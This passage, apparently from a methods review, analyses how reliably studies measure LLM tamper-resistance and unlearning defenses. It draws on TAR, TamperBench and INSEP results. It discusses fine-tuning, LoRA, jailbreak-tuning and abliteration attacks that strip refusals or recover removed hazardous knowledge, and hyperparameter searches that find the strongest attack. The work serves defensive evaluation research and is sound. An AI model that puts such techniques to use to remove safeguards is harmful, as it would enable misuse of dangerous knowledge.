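On the smaller model, RMU is the weakest defense regardless of the attack data. On the larger model, it is the strongest defense against either kind of data alone, but the weakest against both together, where it fails almost completely. Both single-source attacks recovered a good deal from GradDiff and SP, so RMU's strong results against them were not simply due to weak attacks. An evaluator who tested the larger model with only one kind of data would have ranked RMU first.

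A decomposition of these scores, again a new calculation, gives a G of 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.39 for the larger one. Interaction and noise account for 15% of the variance for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. RMU causes almost all of the difference, and without it, G for the larger model is 0.94. The kind of data can therefore add little error when an evaluator compares four defenses but a lot when a fifth is included.

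The attacks in this experiment differ in both the kind and the amount of training data. Each makes one pass over its data, and the retained examples outnumber the forgotten ones by 19 to 1. The attack that trains only on forgotten examples runs for about 50 steps, so its short length may partly explain its weaker results. A cleaner test would give all three attacks the same number of steps and the same batch size, although this would mean many more passes over the smaller dataset.

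The effect of the data also depends on the checkpoint. Chen and colleagues ran the retained-only attack on two RMU checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model, both of which had unlearned a tenth of the authors. Extraction strength rose from 0.056 to 0.291 in one and from 0.035 to only 0.039 in the other.

They also tried less direct data on the second set of checkpoints. After one epoch on a reworded version of the forget set, NPO scored 0.084, almost unchanged from 0.085 before the attack. Mixing the forgotten examples with general text gave 0.099, and an equal mix of forgotten and retained examples gave 0.111. Only the full combination of forgotten and retained examples met the threshold for an effective attack, so the other results are weak evidence of how well the defenses resist indirect data. The step size was the same for every dataset, although Yang and colleagues had found that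 the most harmful step size can differ about tenfold between kinds of data.

Fan and colleagues looked for a broader pattern across twelve unlearning methods, which they sorted into three families. The first, which includes NPO and GradDiff, pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's. The second, which includes RMU and TAR, scrambles the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. The third trains the model to decline or say it doesn't know.

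Among methods without protection against fine-tuning, the first family generally best resisted relearning on the forget set. This ranking could reverse under fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, as it did for NPO and RMU. Within the third family, DPO best resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks but had no consistent advantage against relearning. Most methods with added protection did better against both kinds of attack.

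Chen and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. On the larger model, NPO did better than RMU against the combined data and worse against retained data alone, as expected. But NPO also did worse against forgotten data alone, and on the smaller model it did better than RMU in every case. A method's family is therefore at best a rough guide to which data will defeat it.

### Attacks of up to 10,000 steps

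An attacker faces a different problem when a model never learned something than when the model learned it and then had it suppressed. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch in 2025. They removed documents on hazardous biology from the training data using a keyword list, in some cases with a classifier. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

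For its longest attacks, *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned the models on the WMDP collection of biology papers (24,453 documents). Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens. With 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, that is roughly 9,300 steps, which the paper rounds to 10,000. Each model underwent four such attacks, two that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA, and the paper reports the mean and spread.

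The filtered models resisted these attacks far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods that are also applied after training. When they repeated the attack with ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge that filtering prevents the model from learning.

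O'Brien and colleagues compiled a table comparing their attacks with fine-tuning attacks from ten earlier papers on models with at least a billion parameters. They acknowledge that such attacks are difficult to compare, but theirs were the largest in unique examples, in steps, and in steps multiplied by batch size. Leading on all three measures is much stronger evidence of a large attack than leading on steps alone, because anyone can increase the number of steps by shrinking the batch.

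The models were originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. Someone with enough biology text and computing power could presumably teach a filtered model the subject, so the result is a lower limit on the effort required. It also covers only fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with prompts that contained the relevant passages, all of the defenses failed.

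Filtering helped much less with harmful behavior that doesn't depend on precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful and toxic content. They fine-tuned it on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers for 1,218 steps (five passes at a batch size of 16). The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than an unfiltered one. The finding that filtering resists 10,000 steps is therefore specific to one kind of knowledge as well as to that length of attack.

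### Scoring the whole curve

A score taken only at the end of an attack ignores how the model got there. Dahlgren and Muhamed give the example of two models that end in the same state, one of which stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing while the other fails at step 50. The first is clearly harder to attack. To capture such differences, they test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and compute

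tamper resistance score at step t = safety at t × capability at t

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole attack. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack.

Suppose two models both start with a safety of 0.75, end at 0.30 and keep a capability of 0.60, so both have a final score of 0.18. The integral is 0.42 if safety stays at 0.75 until step 400 and then falls steadily to 0.30 by step 500, but only 0.21 if safety falls steadily to 0.30 over the first 100 steps and stays there.

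Multiplying safety by capability prevents a model that has lost most of its capability from scoring well. TAR had an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144, and came last of the eleven models. A safety of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of the questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers.

But the product also reflects things that have little to do with resistance. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no tamper-resistance defense, came first with 0.358. A model can score high if it starts out good at general tests and weak in biology, even if the attack changes nothing. If all the tests had four options, a model that guessed every answer would score about 0.19, more than TAR and about the same as the smallest Llama model in the comparison. Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish separate curves for safety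 and capability, which are easier to interpret.

They consider the integral stable across attack settings. The top models stayed near the top with four different kinds of attack data. They also attacked Llama 3.1 8B with batch sizes of 8 and 4 for the same number of steps, so the second attack used half as many examples. The integral was 0.314 with the larger batch and 0.292 with the smaller one. That difference is small compared with the full range of scores, but larger than seven of the ten gaps between neighboring models in the ranking. It may be noise, or it may be a shift that would affect every model equally and leave the ranking intact. Testing one model isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

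Averaging scores over a training curve doesn't remove the dependence on length either. If we join the scores from Chen and colleagues' length comparison with straight lines, average extraction strength over the first five epochs is 0.23 for NPO and 0.19 for FRP. Over all ten epochs, the averages nearly double to 0.42 and 0.36, though FRP's remains lower.

The spacing of the measurements also affects the score. Tang and Khanna measured recovery at the start and after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and gave every interval equal weight, so the first step counts as much as the last 32. If a defense held completely until step 32 and then failed steadily, with full recovery at step 64, its recovery score would be 0.07, compared with 0.25 if every step had equal weight. Their weighting suits an attacker who is likely to give up early, but readers can't compare the result directly with an average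 over steps.

The alternative is to give every model the same attack and score it once. Ataee and Triantafillou did this in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) with eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They claim only that a fixed budget shows how the models compare, not how robust each one is in absolute terms. This matches the length decomposition above, where a single training length was enough to rank three defenses (G of 0.88) but gave a poor estimate of their absolute scores (Phi of 0.49).

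Interpreting a single score still requires checking how unlearning changed the model before the attack. In the same experiment, models unlearned with five methods, including RMU and NPO, regained between 0.06 and 0.30 in accuracy on the forgotten material. Models unlearned with six other methods regained at most about 0.01. Three of those six methods had barely changed the model, so it had little to regain, and the other three had severely damaged it. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguished these cases by measuring how much unlearning had changed the model's gradients on forgotten and general text.

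A fixed training budget also fails when curves cross, because the ranking then depends on where the evaluator stops. Saving checkpoints during one long attack would reveal a crossing without extra training. But if the schedule lowers the step size over the run, the checkpoint from halfway through differs from the final model of an attack half as long, because the shorter attack would already have finished lowering its step size.

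## Average results versus the strongest attack found

G and Phi measure how reliably a test estimates average scores, but an attacker keeps only the best result. So a defense could have the best average score in a study, measured very reliably, and still be the easiest to break.

Attackers search for the strongest attack, so the main objection to using generalizability theory here is that it focuses on average results. But the variance components also show how much an attacker gains by searching, and evaluators can repeat whole searches instead of single runs, treating each search as one measurement.

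### Average-case and worst-case claims

Qi and colleagues separate two problems a developer might want to solve. In the average-case problem, an ordinary user accidentally removes a safeguard while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. In the worst-case problem, someone is trying to remove it. A worst-case claim can still have limits, and they compare it to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so it specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time.

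An average across recipes suits the accidental case, because an ordinary user picks one reasonable recipe and has no reason to look for the most damaging one. Including more recipes and seeds would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the worst case.

### The 28 attacks on TAR

The first TAR paper, from August 2024, shows how an average can hide a successful attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the defense with 28 fine-tuning attacks. On average, the attacked models answered 31.3% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the model without a defense. Only two of the attacks used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was not robust to either.

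The two LoRA attacks could hardly affect the average. Even if both had restored accuracy to the full 70.5%, the other 26 attacks would have averaged 28.3%, so the two would have raised the overall average by only 3 points. If half of the attacks had used LoRA, with the same results for each type, the average would have been about 49%. The average therefore depends heavily on how many attacks of each type the evaluators included.

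Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 attacks were versions of one approach, using the same biology dataset with different settings. They recommend accounting for such clusters. A standard formula shows how much the imbalance matters for the choice between LoRA and training all the weights:

effective number of attacks = 28² / (26² + 2²) ≈ 1.15

For averaging out the effect of that one choice, the 28 attacks are worth little more than a single randomly chosen attack.

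The attacks were also not a random sample of what an attacker might do. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of them after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR, then trained the defense against a short version of one of them. That attack's result fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. This is a sensible way to improve a defense, but G is based on the assumption that the tested recipes represent the universe of recipes, and those used to develop the defense will probably make it look better than new ones would.

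A later version of the paper tests 26 attacks, but the number that use LoRA is still two. It averages each attack's results over three seeds, then averages across attacks, which hides the kind of lucky run that broke TAR when Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, where success means passing some harm threshold without ruining the model. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

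chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works one time in twenty has a 5% chance of succeeding in one run, 23% in five and 87% in forty. If each run succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average, which is 20 here. A defense that lowers p from 50% to 5% therefore makes an attack take ten times as many runs on average. A worst-case score would miss this benefit, because a patient attacker will still succeed eventually.

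Independence is a strong assumption, because an attack that fails due to its recipe will also fail with a new seed. If half of all recipes always work against a defense and half never do, an attacker who picks one recipe has a 50% chance of success no matter how many times they run it, while an attacker who switches recipes each time has a 97% chance of success within five tries.

For scores, the corresponding quantity is the expected maximum. If a defense's scores follow a normal distribution, each one equals the mean plus the standard deviation (SD) times a standard normal value z. The highest score comes from the highest z, so

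expected best of k = mean + c_k × SD

where c_k is the expected largest of k standard normal values. It is 0 for one run, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.16 for forty. The gain grows quickly at first and then slows down.

The three-seed results that Nguyen and colleagues reported for RepNoise and BECON show how much this can matter. At a step size of 5e-5, the mean harm scores were almost equal, at about 33%, but the standard deviations were 20.1 and 0.8 points. Under the normal model, the expected best scores are:

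| Number of runs | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 44 | 34 |
| 5 | 56 | 34 |
| 10 | 64 | 35 |

An evaluator who reports averages would call the defenses equal. For an attacker who can afford five runs, RepNoise is much the easier target.

These figures are rough because three seeds give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 10 to 126 points for RepNoise and 0.4 to 5 for BECON. With the low end for RepNoise and the high end for BECON, the expected best of five is 45 for RepNoise and 39 for BECON, so RepNoise still looks weaker. But RepNoise's mean also has a standard error of about 12 points, and an error of that size could easily change the result.

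The normal model is doubtful here too, because RepNoise's three scores look more like one failed attack and two successful ones than like draws from a bell curve. Harm scores also have a ceiling, and even the longest attack in the same paper left RepNoise's score below 60%, so the estimate of 64% for the best of ten tries is probably too high. It is safer to conclude that after a few tries an attacker should expect a score in the forties or fifties from RepNoise and in the thirties from BECON.

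Evaluators can avoid the normal model altogether if they only want to know whether an attacker will beat their best result. Suppose an evaluator makes n runs and an attacker makes k, all independently and from the same universe of recipes. The single highest score is equally likely to come from any of the runs, so

chance that the attacker beats the evaluator's best = k / (n + k)

An attacker who makes as many runs as the evaluator has a 50% chance of finding a stronger attack, and one who makes nine times as many has a 90% chance. The strongest attack an evaluator finds is therefore not an upper limit on what others will find, though it may be close to one if scores are already near a ceiling.

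Repeating an attack and keeping the highest score also exaggerates the result. Some runs do train more harmful models, but chance in scoring can make a model look more harmful than it is. In the BECON tests, random sampling of answers could add a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points, and picking the best of forty could turn that into an apparent gain of 4 points. Evaluators can correct for this by scoring the winning model again with fresh answers and reporting the second score.

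### What the variance components show about a search

For one defense attacked with random recipes and seeds, the spread of scores comes from three components:

expected best of k recipes = mean + c_k × √(σ²(r) + σ²(dr) + σ²(s))

The earlier invented example had variance components of 60 for defense, 100 for recipe, 60 for their interaction and 30 for seed. An attacker who tries ten random recipes would gain about 21 points over the average, while one who runs a typical recipe with ten different seeds would gain about 8. Two randomly chosen defenses would differ by about 9 points on average, so in this example searching over recipes affects the score more than the choice of defense does.

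The components also indicate which kind of effort helps an attacker. A large σ²(r) means that some recipes work well against most defenses, so an attacker can copy a successful recipe from someone else's experiment. A large σ²(dr) means that the attacker has to tune the recipe for each defense. If σ²(s) is large, simply rerunning the attack is worthwhile. An average over recipes would be the same in all three cases.

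If every defense has the same spread, a best-of-k search adds the same amount to each expected score and doesn't change their order. If the spreads differ, as they do for RepNoise and BECON, ranking defenses by maximum can give a different order from ranking them by average. A pooled variance component doesn't show how the spreads differ, so evaluators who care about worst cases should estimate the spread for each defense separately.

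The step-size comparison by Chen and colleagues allows a check with real scores. The following calculation is new. It treats their five step sizes as the whole set of options and asks what extraction strength an attacker could expect after trying one, two or all five, without regard to utility:

| Step sizes tried | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.181 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.227 | 0.174 |
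| 5 | 0.611 | 0.270 | 0.207 |

The order never changes, but the gap between RMU and FRP more than doubles. Ineffective step sizes lower the average but don't affect the maximum once the attacker has tried everything. A worst-case score therefore doesn't need a rule for excluding failed attacks, and that rule caused much of the trouble in the G-studies of step size and optimizer.

### Forty tries for each attack

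The largest study of the strongest attacks is the 2026 benchmark TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Some were base models, some had further training to follow instructions, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defense, including TAR. The benchmark has nine attacks:

- two that fine-tune on harmful examples, one training all the weights and one using LoRA
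- one that uses harmful examples in French
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request has a certain framing
- two that fine-tune on harmless text
- one that changes the model's internal representation of a prompt and leaves the weights alone

For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program called Optuna ran 40 trials. Each trial's recipe combined a step size from a thousandfold range, one of six training lengths, one of two schedules and one of three prompt formats. The optimizer, batch size and number of examples stayed fixed. Optuna picks each new recipe based on earlier results, so it should find strong attacks faster than random guessing.

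Hossain and colleagues then discarded every trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by more than 10% of its original value, and kept the highest remaining StrongREJECT score. They ran 40 trials for each of eight attacks on each of 21 models, or 6,720 in total. They did not search over settings for the attack on internal representations, because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Its results come from a single setting, so they aren't comparable with the best of 40 trials.

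All 21 models, including the five defended ones, exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT under their strongest attacks. This is convincing evidence that none of them can keep refusing when someone searches for a good recipe. It is much weaker evidence about which model is the most resistant. Hossain and colleagues caution that the differences between models are often small and may not be statistically significant. Some of the differences don't reflect refusal at all. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the largest averaged 0.84. Both refused about equally often, but the small model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

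Some defenses look much better on average than against the strongest attack. An earlier version of the paper included results for Triplet, a defense that trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. Triplet lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.25 but the worst score by only 0.01, so it would hinder an attacker who tries one or two of these attacks but barely affect one who tries them all. In the current version, a model defended with TAR still refused 38% of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the same model without a defense, but its worst score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's.

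Even TamperBench's averages are taken over the strongest result found for each of several attacks, not over recipes. The search also looked for the most damaging recipe when the training text was harmless, so those results overstate the risk to an ordinary user who isn't trying to do damage.

### Weak and strong attacks on seven defenses

The five defended models came ready-made from the groups that designed the defenses. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, to three base models. Applying the defense was enough to make some of these models useless. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the accuracy of Llama 3 8B models on MMLU-Pro from about 40% to about 8%, which is no better than guessing on a test whose questions have up to ten options.

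For two of the seven defenses, Booster and a variant of TAR, the researchers also searched for better defense training settings. Booster trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning does little to make it more harmful. The researchers ran 30 trials with different training settings for each defense. To guide the search, they attacked every resulting checkpoint with a weakened version of the attack recipe that had worked best against the undefended model.

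On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the weak attack's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, no configuration scored below 0.82. A paper that tested only the weak attack could truthfully report that Booster had removed almost 90% of the harm. That result is still useful, but it applies when the defender knows the attacker's recipe in advance and the attacker doesn't adapt.

Booster's result also shows why attack strength should not be treated as another random facet in a G-study. Averaging the two scores would give about 0.45, which does not represent the result for either attacker.

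### Search effort and the utility limit as facets

A worst-case score depends on how many trials the evaluator runs, what the search can vary, and how much damage to the model the evaluator accepts. Each of these choices is a facet, because another evaluator could reasonably choose differently.

The number of trials has the most predictable effect. Under the normal model, going from 10 trials to 40 raises the expected maximum by 0.62 standard deviations. Running fewer trials therefore tends to make a defense look better, and two papers that test the same defense with 10 and 40 trials should report different worst scores even if their methods are otherwise identical.

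The strongest attack found also depends on what the search can vary. Hossain and colleagues ran three searches of 70 trials each against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 64 harmful examples and AdamW, the best scores were around 0.63. Allowing SGD and Adafactor as well did not help, and the best recipes still used AdamW. Increasing the data to 3,000 examples raised the best scores to around 0.7. The optimizer result fits the suspicion from the optimizer comparison that the choice of optimizer matters little once the step size suits it, but the searches covered only one model, which had no tamper-resistance defense.

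TamperBench changed in a similar way between versions. The earlier version used smaller datasets for some attacks, and only 2% of its jailbreak-tuning examples were harmful. The current version uses 1,350 examples for every fine-tuning attack, all of them harmful in the malicious attacks, and allows longer training. The lowest worst-case score among the 21 models rose from just above 0.68 to above 0.74, and TAR's advantage over the undefended model shrank from 0.21 to 0.12. Several things changed at once, so we can't attribute these differences to any one of them.

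The utility limit works in the opposite direction, because a stricter limit disqualifies more attacks. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20% in the earlier version, harm scores rose for several models, with double-digit jumps for three Qwen3 models and Triplet. Because the limit affected some models much more than others, it can change the models' order as well as Phi.

The limit on utility loss can also reduce the number of trials that count. Optuna searches for settings that maximize the harm score alone, and Hossain and colleagues check utility only afterward. If 30 of the 40 trials damage the model too much, the reported score is the highest of the remaining 10. A defense that makes models fragile under fine-tuning could look strong for this reason alone. Publishing the number of trials that passed the limit would let readers see when this happens.

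TamperBench measures utility on 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, which makes small losses hard to detect. A model that starts with 45% accuracy answers 63 questions correctly and can lose six and still pass. The public TAR checkpoint, at 18%, answers about 25 correctly and can lose two. If the models sample their answers at random, these counts could have standard deviations of up to about six questions for the first model and five for the TAR checkpoint. With 40 trials, some damaged models are likely to pass by luck, and the search will select one of them if its harm score is high. Retesting the selected model on more questions would catch most such cases.

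The choice of grader can affect the score as much as the limit does. TAR's checkpoint often wrote out an answer without giving its letter, which the automatic grader marked as wrong. With a language model as the grader, the checkpoint's accuracy rose from 18% to 24%.

The result also depends on the choice of utility test. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found that scores on tests of mathematics, conversation, coding and following instructions usually fell when MMLU-Pro scores did, but scores on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to MMLU-Pro scores. A utility limit based on the biology test would have disqualified a different set of attacks.

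Most of these facets should be fixed rather than random, because a score averaged over limits of 10% and 50%, or over searches of 5 and 500 trials, is not useful. A developer can state the values used, just as a safe's rating specifies 15 minutes, and report the worst score for each of several budgets. The training seeds, scoring seeds and search path remain random.

### How to measure the variance between searches

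If an evaluator repeats the whole 40-trial search with new seeds, the strongest attack will come out differently. The variance of the result from one search to the next is a new component, σ²(search), and it takes over the role that seed noise played for single runs. For a fixed budget, search space and utility limit, the model is

worst score found = overall mean + defense + search within defense

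The formulas are simpler versions of those for single attacks. With n_b complete searches for each defense,

σ²(search) = variance of the results for one defense, averaged over defenses

σ²(d) = variance of the defense averages − σ²(search)/n_b

G = σ²(d) / [σ²(d) + σ²(search)/n_b]

Here σ²(d) measures how much defenses differ in the expected strength of the strongest attack that such a search finds. A high G in this design therefore applies to worst cases at a given budget, which answers the objection that the theory can only describe averages. Larger attack budgets would still need a separate study.

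One search is usually not enough to measure the strongest attack's score reliably. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 40 runs has a standard deviation about half that of a single run, while the average of the 40 has less than a sixth, so the maximum is about three times as noisy as the average. Scores near a ceiling vary less, which probably helps when almost every attack succeeds, but the defenses also barely differ in that case.

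Hossain and colleagues report only one search for each model and attack, so we cannot estimate σ²(search) from their results. With one search per model, the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2σ²(search)). TAR's advantage of 0.12 in the worst score would exceed this only if the standard deviation between searches were below about 0.043. Triplet's advantage of 0.01 would require a standard deviation below 0.004, which is hard to believe for a procedure with this many random parts.

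Repeating searches takes a lot of compute, but even a modest study would help a lot. Three searches on each of five defenses, with 40 trials per search, would take 600 runs for one type of attack. They would give ten degrees of freedom for estimating σ²(search), compared with two for the spread of a single defense measured with three seeds.

A cheaper option is to pick recipes at random. If the trials are independent, an evaluator can run N of them once and calculate the expected best of any smaller number k:

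expected best of k = sum over i from k to N of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)] × (i-th lowest score)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k trials in which the i-th lowest score is the highest. The table above for Chen and colleagues' step sizes uses this formula. An evaluator with 200 random trials could also split them into five separate searches of 40 and calculate σ²(search) directly. Trials that fail the utility limit should still count, with the model's score from before the attack, because an attacker would have had to run them too.

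Optuna bases each choice on the results of earlier trials, so the trials are not independent, although Hossain and colleagues describe them that way. Reshuffling them would therefore not reproduce what a new search would do, and the evaluator has to start the search again from the beginning. The evaluator can still use the record of one search to see the best score after 10, 20 and 40 trials, without running any more. If that score is still rising at the end, the budget was too small to support a claim about much stronger attackers.

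## Whether defenses keep their order when the recipe changes

A developer who picks the best-scoring defense from one study is assuming that it would also have scored best under other recipes. The G coefficient only partly tests that assumption. It measures how well scores agree across recipes, so a single defense that fails under every recipe can raise it even when the order of the leading defenses changes from one recipe to the next. We need rank statistics to measure those changes in order.

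### Pairs that swap, rank correlation and first place

The most direct statistic is the share of pairs that swap. Take every pair of defenses and count how often the better one under the first recipe is the worse one under the second. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, puts the same information on another scale:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that swap)

Tau is 1 when two recipes rank the defenses in the same order, 0 when half the pairs of defenses swap, and −1 when the order reverses completely. It also helps to report whether the same defense comes first under both recipes.

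Tau can be high even when two recipes disagree about which defense is best. Six defenses form 15 pairs, so if the recipes disagree only about the order of the top two, tau is 0.87. It is also 0.87 if they disagree only about the bottom two, which matters much less to someone choosing a defense. With 20 defenses, tau could be 0.99 despite a change of winner. Tau can also be low when the recipes agree on the best defense but rank the others very differently.

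Ranks don't reflect the size of a gap, so a swap between scores 0.002 apart counts as much as one between scores 0.4 apart. They are also less informative when there are only a few defenses. Three defenses have only six possible orders, so two recipes would produce the same order one time in six by chance.

### FRP's eight wins

The best evidence for a stable order comes from Chen and colleagues' attacks on the one-billion-parameter Llama model. They changed the step size, optimizer, data and length of training one at a time, which gave 18 attacks, and counted eight as effective. In all eight, FRP had the lowest extraction strength and NPO beat RMU, so tau is 1 between any two of these attacks.

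The eight attacks are not independent tests, because they all use the same data, the same seed and one checkpoint per defense, and five of them differ only in length, from one epoch to ten. The order also depends slightly on how we define the score. If we measure the rise from the score before the attack, FRP beats NPO in every attack except the one-epoch attack at a step size of 1e-5, where NPO rose by 0.052 and FRP by 0.058.

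FRP has low utility, so it may outperform the other defenses by damaging the model. To check, Chen and colleagues built RMU and FRP at several strengths and compared checkpoints of similar utility. FRP still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU. They did not make this comparison for NPO.

FRP also did best with other models and subjects. Among the methods Chen and colleagues considered usable, it scored lowest after fine-tuning on retained data, both on cybersecurity questions with Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B and on news articles with Llama-2-7B. The Zephyr results also show why defenses need to be tested under attack. RMU had the lowest accuracy before fine-tuning, at 0.270 against FRP's 0.344, and the highest afterwards, at 0.424 against 0.376.

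### Is it fair to discard attacks that recover little?

The results were different for the ten attacks that Chen and colleagues left out. RMU had the lowest score in most of them. It looked like the best of the three defenses at the smallest step size but was the worst at the next one. Two of the three pairs therefore swapped order, and tau between the two rankings was −0.33.

However, the order at the smallest step size was RMU, FRP, NPO, the same as before any attack. Both versions of SGD also gave that order. An attack that barely changes the models leaves their ranking unchanged, which is a good reason to leave it out of the comparison.

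Authors who choose the rule after seeing the scores can drop attacks that don't suit them. Here the exact threshold made little difference, because any value from 0.10 to 0.32 would have selected the same eight attacks. The rule also could not have produced a consistent order by itself, because it requires only that some defense fail under each attack, not that the same one fail every time.

A more serious problem arises when all the defenses resist a perfectly good attack. The rule then throws the attack out as ineffective, along with the evidence that they resisted it. This seems to have happened with two kinds of attack data. The main experiments in the same paper used the same recipes on other checkpoints of the same defenses, and there the attacks worked:

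| Attack data | Checkpoints | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained only | Main results | 0.291 | 0.285 | 0.100 |
| Retained only | Variations | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forgotten only | Main results | 0.420 | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Forgotten only | Variations | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

Both attacks can recover knowledge from an RMU model, so the low scores of RMU's second checkpoint count as resistance. If we include these two attacks, FRP comes first in eight of ten rather than all eight, and RMU comes first in the other two.

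An evaluator can fairly discard an attack that works on nothing, provided they decide this using a model outside the comparison, before attacking the defenses. Publishing the rejected attacks' scores lets readers try a different rule. Hossain and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting their 10% limit on utility loss in advance, but that limit only removes destructive attacks and doesn't identify weak ones.

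### The base model and the training run

In the table above, the order also reverses completely between the two sets of checkpoints under the same recipe. With retained data only, the order is FRP, NPO, RMU for the first set and RMU, NPO, FRP for the second. NPO is within 0.006 of a neighbor in both sets, so the substantial change is RMU's move from last to first. Different training settings could explain this as easily as chance could.

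The base model can have a similar effect. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two sizes of Llama with three kinds of attack data. One of the six, gradient ascent, wrecked some of the models, so the comparisons here cover the other five. For the models that had unlearned a twentieth of the authors, the published scores give these rank statistics, averaged over the three pairs of attacks in the first two rows:

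| What changes | What stays the same | Pairs that swap | Tau | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack data | 1-billion model | 13% | 0.73 | FRP every time |
| Attack data | 3-billion model | 40% | 0.20 | RMU twice, FRP once |
| Model size | Retained data only | 60% | −0.20 | FRP, then RMU |
| Model size | Forgotten data only | 40% | 0.20 | FRP, then RMU |
| Model size | Both kinds of data | 10% | 0.80 | FRP on both |

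Changing the model size reordered the defenses at least as much as changing the data did, except under the strongest attack. Chen and colleagues also varied how much the models had to forget, which gave 18 combinations of model size, attack data and forget-set size. Among the same five methods, FRP came first in 14 combinations, including all six in which the attack used both kinds of data. RMU came first in the other four, all with the larger model and only one kind of attack data.

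Hossain and colleagues found that further training after pretraining appeared to affect tamper resistance in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3 models. A ranking of defenses on one base model is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another, even with the same fine-tuning recipe.

### Seven defenses under five attacks

Larger comparisons exist for attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on eight base models. Four of its five attacks are forms of abliteration, in which the attacker compares a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, finds the directions that separate the two, and edits the weights to remove them. The fifth, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer without changing the weights.

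Ranking the defenses by their average harm over the base models, with 1 the safest, gives:

| Defense | Affine editing | Difference in means | Self-organizing map | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AMRA | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LAT | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| RR | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| ART | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Booster | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| ReFAT | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

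Between two of these attacks, an average of 21% of the defense pairs swap order, and the average tau is 0.58. LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, accounts for much of this instability, as RMU did. It is involved in more than half of the swaps, and ranks as the safest defense under two attacks but sixth of seven under another. Without LAT, only 12% of the pairs swap.

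No single attack was the strongest everywhere. Heretic, which searches for the best edit automatically, did the most harm to all eight base models when they were undefended. But against INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues designed, the self-organizing map was strongest on four of the eight. The researchers measured how consistently the five attacks ranked across base models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.79 for LAT and only 0.04 for AMRA. An evaluator therefore can't pick one attack as the hardest and use it alone to compare defenses.

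Low harm can also come from a broken model. On one base model, LAT refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore rank defenses by a composite:

composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and acceptance of harmless requests) × (share of general knowledge kept)

By this measure, INSEP ranked first on all eight base models by average harm across the attacks, and on seven by harm under the most harmful attack. The order below it changed a great deal. Between average and worst-case harm, 8 of the 21 pairs of defenses swapped order, and AMRA rose from last to third. The resulting tau of only 0.24 greatly understates how stable first place was.

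That stability depends on one defense, INSEP, which its own designers tested. The attackers also drew their prompts largely from the sources used to train INSEP, although a smaller test with prompts from elsewhere gave similar results. Without INSEP, five different defenses come first across the eight base models, so which of the six older defenses looks best depends mostly on the base model the evaluator used.

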